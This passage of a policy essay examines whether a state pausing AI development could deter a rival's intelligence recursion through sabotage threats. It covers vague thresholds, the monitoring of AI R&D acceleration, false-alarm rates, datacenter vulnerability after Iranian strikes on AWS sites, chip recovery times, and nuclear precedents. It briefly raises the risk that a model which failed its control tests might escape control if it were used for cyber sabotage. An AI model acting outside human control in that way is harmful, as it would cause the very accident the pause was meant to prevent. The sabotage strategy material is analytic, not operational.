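A rival can also approach a recursion so gradually that the leader never finds a good moment to object. MIRI compares this to the "salami slicing" that strategists worry about in Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor takes a little at a time and no single step seems to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney raise the same difficulty for China, asking at what level of AI development it should act if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence.

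In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for some of the slices in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which aims to give the public and governments a better view of the company's work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

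Anthropic had not started a recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, because the share of fully autonomous work was zero, although the share that Claude led had grown more than twentyfold in six months. A foreign government could have set a threshold at, say, 10 or 50 percent, but it would have been arbitrary and very hard to check. Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in its own records. Claude worked out how much AI had contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A company that expected a missile strike for reaching 50 percent would have a strong reason to grade itself lower.

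The speed of the research matters more to a pausing leader than who leads it, and the evidence on speed also favours the critics. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers, because AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that research would speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

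In the earlier example of a twelve-month pause, the rival reached the safety gate at month 6 and the threshold at month 9. If AI assistance doubles its pace, it reaches them at months 3 and 4.5, without doing anything forbidden. METR's estimate covers one American company and mostly tasks with clear answers, so a rival might speed up by less. Still, a threshold that permits unlimited AI-assisted research would leave the leader exposed to much of what it fears.

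Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a rival using slower, supervised methods is doing what everyone wants. That is a fair answer if the worry is losing control of AI, but it does less to reassure a leader who worries about being overtaken.

### How much warning the leader would have

MIRI thinks a recursion might run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the recursion. They add that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use the same monitoring tools to enforce earlier thresholds with wider margins.

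Nobody has yet observed a recursion, so both sides are forecasting. Events in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to recognise that research has sped up. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large speed-up. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, with a higher figure described as plausible, and METR calculated from its data that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

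METR then reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. Later that month, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

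Taking sixteen weeks to recognise a recursion is tolerable if the recursion takes three years, but if it takes six months, more than half the warning time is gone before the leader starts to decide. Evaluators whom the company had invited in needed sixteen weeks, although they were writing a careful public review and not trying to raise an alarm as quickly as possible. An intelligence agency might accept a rougher answer sooner.

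Anthropic's use of expectation suggests a way for a leader to gain time to respond. The leader could base its own threshold on a forecast, and threaten to act once it expects the rival to begin a recursion within, say, six months. But it would then be threatening to attack over something that had not happened. The rival would also find it hard to comply, since it cannot observe the leader's forecast or be certain what would change it.

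### Seeing into a rival's laboratories

Even when a company cooperates, it is hard to tell how much its AI research is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal performance data (including data on unreleased models), staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 people. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Lorica notes that estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included.

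Outsiders without such access would have seen less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed, apart from one jump with its model Mythos. The steady acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. A leader that judged its rival by released models could miss it.

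Experts also disagree about what the public figures mean. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributes per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred from public figures that AI had plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, but some METR colleagues disagreed.

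Specialists also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to boost productivity about ten times more than it did before progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to imply that staff would have to work about 40 times faster, and guesses that about five times would be enough. If specialists reading the same English-language documents can differ by a factor of eight, an agency relying on stolen files and satellite pictures is unlikely to judge a foreign project's progress with much confidence.

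Jason Ross Arnold's guest essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons why MAIM would run into this kind of trouble. Governments mostly watch compute, chips and datacenters, but progress may come from new algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data. Progress may also come in bursts, too quickly for spies and analysts to keep up. The work is spread across many organisations, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Finally, espionage can make relations worse, because a spy who learns how far a project has got may also bring home the secrets needed to copy it.

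Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, was developed with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The case illustrates how poorly chips predict progress, but DeepSeek was catching up with the frontier. A rival that wants to go well past it with a fleet of AI researchers would probably need far more hardware. The point about speed seems more serious, since hiring more analysts would not slow down a breakthrough.

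The leader may also find monitoring harder than its rival does. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese laboratories have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Anyone can test the many models that Chinese companies publish openly, but a rival under threat of sabotage could stop publishing and put out false information to make its progress look slower. Wildeford and Delaney describe deliberate concealment as one option for a state that decides not to give in to MAIM.

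It was easier to tell when a rival had crossed the nuclear threshold. In 1949, weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and Washington learned that the American monopoly had ended. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior officials still refused to believe it until analysts showed them corroborating evidence. Nothing equivalent to the filters is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, according to the essay, and people may come to recognise it only gradually.

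Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but argue that it does so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a leader would want to know about its rival's progress even if it had never threatened anyone, if only to decide how long it can safely pause. The threat adds a commitment to act on that knowledge. With that commitment in place, an analyst's mistake could lead to an attack, rather than to a bad budget or a pause that ended too soon.

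### Whether a vague threshold can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja are willing to start with a vague threshold because they think deterrence works by shaping what the other side believes about its risks. A government can do this with exact limits, with ambiguity or by talking. They point out that much of the law relies on loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrains behaviour. They consider tax law, which tries to avoid such words, especially fragile. But they agree that a threshold can be too vague, and that a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI".

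Ambiguity has one advantage for a leader who faces salami slicing. A rival that doesn't know exactly where the line is may keep some distance from it, rather than working right up to it.

The comparison with law is weaker because a judge decides what is reasonable after hearing both sides, and the parties can study earlier cases. Under MAIM, the leader would be accuser, judge and enforcer, with no earlier cases to go by. Hendrycks and Khoja also use the example of the power grid. States can be vague about how they would respond to an attack on the grid because a blackout makes the attack obvious. With a recursion, both the act and the response would be uncertain.

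A vague threshold also makes assurance harder. The man in Schelling's example has to know which step will get him shot. A rival that cannot tell what the leader will tolerate gains less by holding back, because it cannot be confident that stopping will keep it safe. A leader therefore needs a clearer threshold if it wants its rival to stop at a safety gate than if it only wants to make a bid for dominance look risky.

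Hendrycks and Khoja hope that talks between governments would supply the missing clarity. Anthropic and METR had a written threshold, good relations and a large shared body of evidence, but they still came to different views about the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Anthropic's own announcement was based on what it expected to happen. Two hostile governments are unlikely to do better with a threshold of this kind, but they might with one that involves less interpretation, such as the number of chips at a named site. Anthropic and METR did agree on the more important question of whether the July models were dangerous. Talks between governments could perhaps settle some cases in the same way, without agreeing on a definition.

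### Using threats to gain transparency

Better access to the rival's project would ease most of these problems, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states demand it under threat of sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular. The leader threatens sabotage if the rival crosses a threshold, but it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed without the access that the threat is meant to secure. A rival that understands this can refuse inspection and continue its project, fairly confident that the leader will not know when to act.

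MIRI suggests that a state could avoid this circularity by threatening AI projects that are not dangerous or assets that have nothing to do with AI. The leader could, for example, threaten to attack the rival's ports unless the rival opened its laboratories, and it would know at once whether the rival had complied. MIRI says this kind of threat appears to be unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that anyone relying on information obtained this way would have to examine it very carefully. A pausing leader would have particular trouble making such a threat, because it would also be trying to persuade the rival that the pause is not a trick.

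The problem is probably less circular than the objection suggests, because a leader can already learn something about a rival's work from satellite images, chip sales and intercepted messages. It could begin with a threshold it can see, such as a very large new datacenter whose owner will not explain its purpose, and use that to bargain for access to what it cannot see. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and mature into international verification. A leader that has paused could also offer access to its own stopped project in exchange, which would make the demand look less like blackmail. But until the rival agrees, the leader would have to decide how to respond to reported crossings using poor information.

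### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold in any given year. If it does, the leader's intelligence agencies raise an alarm 70 percent of the time. If it does not, they still raise one 10 percent of the time. They might do so, as in an example of Arnold's, because they see the rival stockpiling advanced chips and do not realise that it is building a national cloud computing service.

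Over 1,000 such years, the rival would cross the threshold in 50, and the agencies would catch 35 of those crossings. In the other 950 years, they would raise 95 false alarms. Of the 130 alarms in total, 35, or about 27 percent, would be real. Most would be false because years without a crossing are so much more common.

| Case | Yearly chance of crossing | Crossings detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
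|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5% | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| Better detection | 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| Fewer false alarms | 5% | 70% | 2% | 65% |
| Two independent alarms required | 5% | 49% | 1% | 72% |
| Rival likely to cross | 30% | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Rival almost always deterred | 1% | 70% | 10% | 7% |

Improving detection from 70 to 95 percent barely makes an alarm more believable, while cutting false alarms helps a great deal. The leader could cut false alarms by waiting until a second, independent source agrees, but this takes time and would catch only 49 percent of crossings instead of 70. If the leader still has a 0.6 chance of deciding to attack and the attack has a 0.6 chance of working, the overall chance of stopping the rival falls from about 0.25 to 0.18, and the threat was already too weak at 0.25.

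The last row is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on deterrence. If the threat works well, the rival rarely crosses the threshold, so nearly all the alarms are false. A leader whose threat has deterred a rival for years should therefore be more sceptical of an alarm than one whose rival was always likely to cross.

With the starting figures, if a leader struck at every alarm, nearly three out of four strikes would hit a rival that had kept to the limit. A strike that is certain to work is justified only if ignoring a real crossing would be at least 2.7 times as bad as attacking a compliant rival. If the strike works 60 percent of the time, the ratio rises to about 4.5. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might judge that either ratio is met, and could start a war by mistake. The rival would also learn from the attack that keeping to the limit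 does not protect it, so the leader could hardly expect the rival to hold back again.

Ending the pause is a milder response, and the leader can partly undo it by pausing again. It would still be unnecessary after 73 percent of alarms, and each time the leader would give up safety work it had judged important enough to pause for. Even if the rival never crosses the threshold, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10 percent in one year and about 41 percent in five. A leader who promised to restart at the first alarm would therefore have a fair chance of completing a one-year pause but a rather poor chance of completing a five-year one.

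The leader can do better by treating a first alarm as a reason to investigate. It could demand an explanation from the rival, assign more analysts and prepare to restart its own project without yet doing so. This works only if the threshold leaves enough time. The leader may have many months to find out what a half-built datacenter is for. But if the alarm concerns a recursion that might finish within weeks, the leader may have to rely on a report that is probably wrong to decide whether to strike, restart or do nothing.

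Monitoring of this quality is more useful for reassurance. If a year passes without an alarm, the chance that the rival crossed the threshold that year falls from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent, which could help a government justify continuing its pause. But a rival that means to cross will try to hide it. If concealment cuts the detection rate to 30 percent, a year without an alarm lowers the chance only to about 3.9 percent.

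## Whether datacenters can be disabled, and for how long

If the leader trusts an alarm and decides to act, it could try to damage one of the rival's datacenters, stop one training run or halt the rival's entire AI effort. Damaging a datacenter is the easiest, but it stops a training run only if the developer has no copy of the model saved elsewhere or no other chips to continue on. Developers save copies at intervals, so an interrupted run may lose only the work done since the last one. To halt the entire effort, the leader would have to leave the rival without enough working chips anywhere.

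A pausing leader needs to halt its rival's whole effort, or at least delay it for a long time. In the example of a twelve-month pause, a rival that crossed a threshold at the safety gate had to be delayed by six months. The delay ends when the rival resumes the work at any site, even if the damaged one has not been repaired.

### Where the chips are

AI datacenters are easy to find. *Data centers*, a public database that the nonprofit Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and building permits, lists 96 sites. Together they could draw 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11. An intelligence agency can presumably find more sites.

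Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the largest sites, has about 1.1 million, and the top five sites, all American, have almost 4.4 million between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, after it grew 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued through 2026, the five sites would hold a little under a tenth of the total by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites held 44 percent of the total in September 2026.

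This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that AI projects are exposed to sabotage, as does the lax security at the laboratories. The chip supply is even more concentrated than the datacenters, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But an attack on that supply would hurt both sides and leave the rival with the chips it already had.

Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Whether there are hundreds depends on what counts as a target. The United States has 5,427 datacenters of all kinds, according to Stanford HAI, but far fewer could host frontier training. But the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September count held less than half of the world's AI computing power.

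If the leader is the United States, the targets are in China, and China's chips are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In another Epoch AI dataset, *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which covers large clusters, China's share was 15 percent in May 2025. By the end of 2025, smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's chips, and the owners of those chips have good reason to hide them. Epoch AI's estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

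Those estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than two sites the size of Colossus 2 would hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's known AI datacenters, a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the leader destroyed it, China would lose around 4 percent of its 2025 stock. Most of the huge, conspicuous sites that make AI look vulnerable belong to the leader.

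### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters

Spies and hackers had targeted datacenters before, but Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* says no country had deliberately attacked commercial ones in wartime until 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Iran was retaliating for a joint American and Israeli military campaign.

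A third AWS site, in Bahrain, also suffered damage. AWS attributed it to a nearby drone strike, while *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes it to debris. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires.

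AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites that are supposed to back each other up. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that rented servers, file storage and databases all failed. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that zones protect against a local failure, such as a fire or a power cut. The standard recovery plans failed because several zones were lost at the same time.

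On 11 March, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces hit a Tehran datacenter belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon datacenter in Bahrain on 1 April, and the next day Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle datacenter in Dubai. A second zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed that month, which took the whole region offline.

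Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported after the April strikes that AWS expected repairs to take several months. Repairs have taken longer than that. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that the company could not restart several of its Bahrain sites.

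A handful of drones disabled large commercial datacenters for more than six months, which might encourage a leader who needs a six-month delay. But the outage was much shorter for most customers. AWS said that most customers in both regions had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, some by using backups. An AI developer that expected sabotage would surely keep copies of its models in several places. However, moving a frontier training run is harder than moving a bank's payment system, because few sites have enough suitable chips.

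The strikes are good evidence about cloud datacenters within range of a hostile regional power. Georgia Tech describes such sites as large, relatively fragile and without their own air defences, and suggests that Iran may have hit them because it could. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, but defenders intercepted the vast majority and only four struck datacenters.

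A frontier AI site in Inner Mongolia or Ohio is a very different target, because an attacker would have to reach deep into a nuclear-armed state and probably hit many sites before the defender could move its work or protect the rest. Iran was already at war, whereas a leader enforcing a threshold might have to start a war. There is also no evidence that the Gulf sites were used to train frontier models.

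An attacker also has to know what a datacenter is doing. RUSI points out that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether, or how much, an enemy uses a particular cloud site, because cloud companies do not publish where they keep each customer's work and can move it between regions. A leader that wanted to stop one dangerous training run would have the same trouble identifying which building to disable.

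### How much the leader would have to disable

The number of sites that the leader must disable depends on how much of the rival's computing power the dangerous project needs. Suppose the rival has 20 equal sites. If the project needs 15 of them, the leader has to disable only 6 to stop it. If it needs 5, the leader has to disable 16. The earlier example gave the whole attack a 0.6 chance of working. If 0.6 is instead the chance at each site, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping the project varies enormously:

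| Sites the project needs, out of 20 | Sites the leader must disable | Chance of success if each attack works 60% of the time | Chance of success if each works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 11 | 76% | over 99% |
| 5 | 16 | 5% | 63% |

The outcomes would not be independent in practice, because sites that run the same software or share a power supply could fail together, and an attack in stages would alert the operators of the surviving sites. But the calculation shows why spare capacity protects a project so well. A leader with a mediocre chance of disabling each site would almost certainly stop a project that used most of the rival's chips, but almost certainly fail to stop one that used a quarter of them.

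American developers could draw on a lot of spare computing capacity if they lost their own. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's supply lies outside the top laboratories. If someone attacked an American project, the government could order those companies to give it computing power.

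China has less spare computing power. A project the size of Colossus 2 would use more than half of the computing power China had at the end of 2025, which is close to the middle row of the table. Sabotage therefore looks more promising against a rival that is short of chips, if the leader can find the chips.

This advantage will shrink if dangerous work comes to need fewer chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Matching an older system with a smaller model is much easier than building the first superintelligence, but a rival's project that needs 15 of its sites this year might need only 5 a few years later.

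### How long replacement would take

A new AI datacenter takes from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build, according to Epoch AI figures in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). If the rival had to start from empty land, even the fastest project would take longer than a one-year pause. The rival could save time by installing chips in nearly finished buildings or by clearing out datacenters used for ordinary computing.

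The supply of chips may then set the pace. Suppose a rival's stock of chips was growing by a factor of g each year before the attack, that the attack destroys a fraction f of the stock, and that deliveries afterwards continue on schedule. After t years, the new deliveries amount to gᵗ − 1 times the original stock. The rival is back to where it was when this equals f, so the recovery time in years is:

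t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

| Growth of the rival's chip stock before the attack | Recovery time if it loses half its chips | Recovery time if it loses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year, the recent world rate | 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 times a year | 7 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times a year | 12 months | 21 months |

If a rival's stock of chips grows at the recent world rate, destroying all of them would set it back only seven months, because so many of the chips it will own next year have not been made yet. This assumes that the rival has somewhere to install the new chips and that the attack does not interrupt deliveries, so the delay could be much longer. It could also be shorter if the project did not need all of the destroyed chips.

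China would probably recover more slowly than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also rates China as 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply. Replacing the buildings might be less of a problem than replacing the chips, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has contrasted China's speed of construction with the three years it takes to build an American datacenter.

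If the leader could also keep replacement chips out of China, the same attack would delay China for longer. A leader that attacked datacenters while smugglers and foreign suppliers kept delivering chips would face most of the consequences of sabotage but gain only a few months of delay.

### Burying sites and spreading them out

A rival that takes the threat seriously will try to protect its project. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, drawing on Mueller's chapter, describes three ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed: strengthening the buildings, hiding them, and making the project better able to continue after damage. Strategists would call this deterrence by denial too, but here the rival is using it to deter the leader from attacking.

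Burying a datacenter takes too long to help in a race where the two sides are months apart. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an estimate that implies an underground site would take six to ten years to build if an ordinary one takes two. A rival could still start early and bury only part of its capacity. The UAE is already considering underground datacenters after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

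Spreading the work across many datacenters could be quicker. In December 2025, China switched on a network that links computing centres in 40 cities through more than 34,000 miles of optical fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a datacenter vendor, repeats a claim that the network works at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single datacenter. That would be remarkable if it held for frontier training, which needs chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly. A leading model trained this way would be better evidence.

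An intelligence recursion might be easier to spread across many datacenters than a training run, because thousands of AIs researching separate problems would need to exchange data far less often than the chips in one training run do. The AIs would still need large clusters for their biggest experiments, and those clusters would remain good targets. But a leader that disabled them might slow the recursion without stopping it.

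The Iranian strikes probably make governments less willing to follow the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to leave their projects exposed. Any government that watched AWS lose data in Bahrain has learned to keep copies in several places. Copies are also much cheaper than bunkers, and much harder for an adversary to object to, because ordinary companies keep them too.

When a rival relies on spare capacity, the chips it holds in reserve do not speed up its research, and every additional site gives spies another way in. If the reserve chips serve customers instead of sitting idle, the rival loses very little progress until it needs them.

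### Cyberattacks when AI can find the flaws

A cyberattack could reach a datacenter deep inside a nuclear-armed state without anyone firing a missile. Georgia Tech mentions a 2024 case in which Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a datacenter linked to the Russian military. But an attack that wipes data usually leaves the chips working, so a developer with intact backups can resume work once it has cleaned its systems. Covert sabotage might cause a longer delay, because the developer could keep training a damaged model for months without realising it needed to start again.

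In 2026, AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Defenders can search their own code with the same tools and have better access to it, but they also have to write, test and install each repair, often while the system is running. Attackers probably gain more while AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The advantage could move to defenders if they eventually work through the backlog and use AI to write safer code. Wildeford and Delaney similarly expect that advances in cyber offence or defence could change how easily a state can steal a rival's models.

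AI developers are likely to secure their software earlier than most organizations. They have money, skilled staff and the best models, and a threat of sabotage would give them a strong reason to hurry. The power companies and equipment suppliers they depend on may take much longer, so a datacenter could remain vulnerable to attacks on those companies even after its owner had secured its own software.

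The leader's cyber capabilities therefore go out of date. Suppose the leader starts the pause knowing ten ways to disrupt the rival's project, and the rival blocks a fifth of the remaining ways each month. By month 9, when the rival reaches a threshold three months past the safety gate, only one or two would be left. The leader can keep looking for new ones, but it also has to keep checking that the old ones still work, and each check risks revealing them to the rival.

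If the leader pauses, it can go on using the models it already has, which remain better than the rival's for the first six months of the example. After that, the rival's models are more advanced and the rival can use them to secure its datacenters, so the leader's cyber threat weakens just as the rival approaches the threshold. The leader's missiles and drones, however, do not depend on its newest model.

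A leader with about seven times as much computing power can run many more copies of an older model to search for flaws, which may make up for a lag of a few months. It is unlikely to make up for a lag of several years, so a long pause would leave the leader relying increasingly on physical attacks, which are far more dangerous to carry out.

The leader could exempt cyber operations from the pause and keep training models for them. But a model that is better at hacking would probably also be better at AI research, so the rival would have good reason to call the pause fake. The model that failed its safety tests may well be the leader's best at hacking, so the leader might also be tempted to use it. If that model failed because nobody could show that it would stay under control, releasing it into a rival's datacenters would risk the accident that the leader had paused to prevent.

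## What sabotage and strikes have done to past weapons programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so nuclear history is a reasonable place to look for estimates. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941. An adviser to a pausing leader would want to know how each target responded and how long the attack delayed it, since the leader in the twelve-month example needed six months.

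### Iraq and Syria

Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in April 1979 and damaged the reactor cores meant for Iraq. Iraq still got its reactor, but on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

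Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it hardly delayed Iraq, because the reactor was a poor source of material for bombs. The US Congressional Research Service estimated soon after the raid that Iraq would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had caught Iraq cheating.

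After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise their new sites and spread them out.

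Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Reiter, however, says Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, before the raid. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, so the raid is unlikely to explain all of the programme's growth. Still, the programme became much larger and much harder to detect, and continued until the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991.

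Israel's strike on Syria was a clearer success. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and heavily damaged it before it could operate. Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. As far as anyone has shown, Syria never tried to rebuild. One raid was enough because Syria had only one critical site, relied on foreign help and was not close to a bomb.

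### Iran

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Stuxnet worm as its precedent for covert sabotage. In 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, or about 11 percent of the machines it could have affected, according to MIRI. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Public estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. The setback was modest, but the attack did not start a war.

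In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's three main nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that American aircraft dropped 12 bunker-buster bombs on Fordow, a plant deep under a mountain, and may have made it inoperable. The attacks also destroyed Iran's above-ground centrifuge factories.

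Governments disagreed widely about the delay. The White House said the bombing had "totally obliterated" the sites. Within days, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear program* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) described an early Pentagon assessment that put the delay at no more than a few months. Other American and Israeli intelligence reports put it at anywhere from one or two years to "several", according to *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (The Algemeiner, 2025).

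A later American estimate is more useful because it gives figures for before and after. Middle East Eye (2026) reports that before the attack, US intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and after it, in about nine months to a year. The bombing therefore added between three and nine months. The midpoint, six months, is the delay the leader needed.

This estimate is for how long Iran would take if it hurried. Iran has actually lost more time than that. More than a year after the bombing, in the summer of 2026, satellite images still showed no sign that it had resumed enrichment or tried to retrieve its uranium, according to Ynetnews. A rival that had just crossed an AI threshold would presumably rush to recover, so the shorter estimate is probably the better guide.

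The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* reports that they aimed mostly at conventional military targets, although Israel also hit several important nuclear sites. After two months, the war had spread to commercial datacenters in the Gulf, but American intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. In August, the physicist James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment still thought Iran could build one in less than a year, perhaps much less.

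One reason is that Iran's uranium probably survived. Before the 2025 attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates this figure to 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, can no longer establish how much of this uranium Iran has or where it is.

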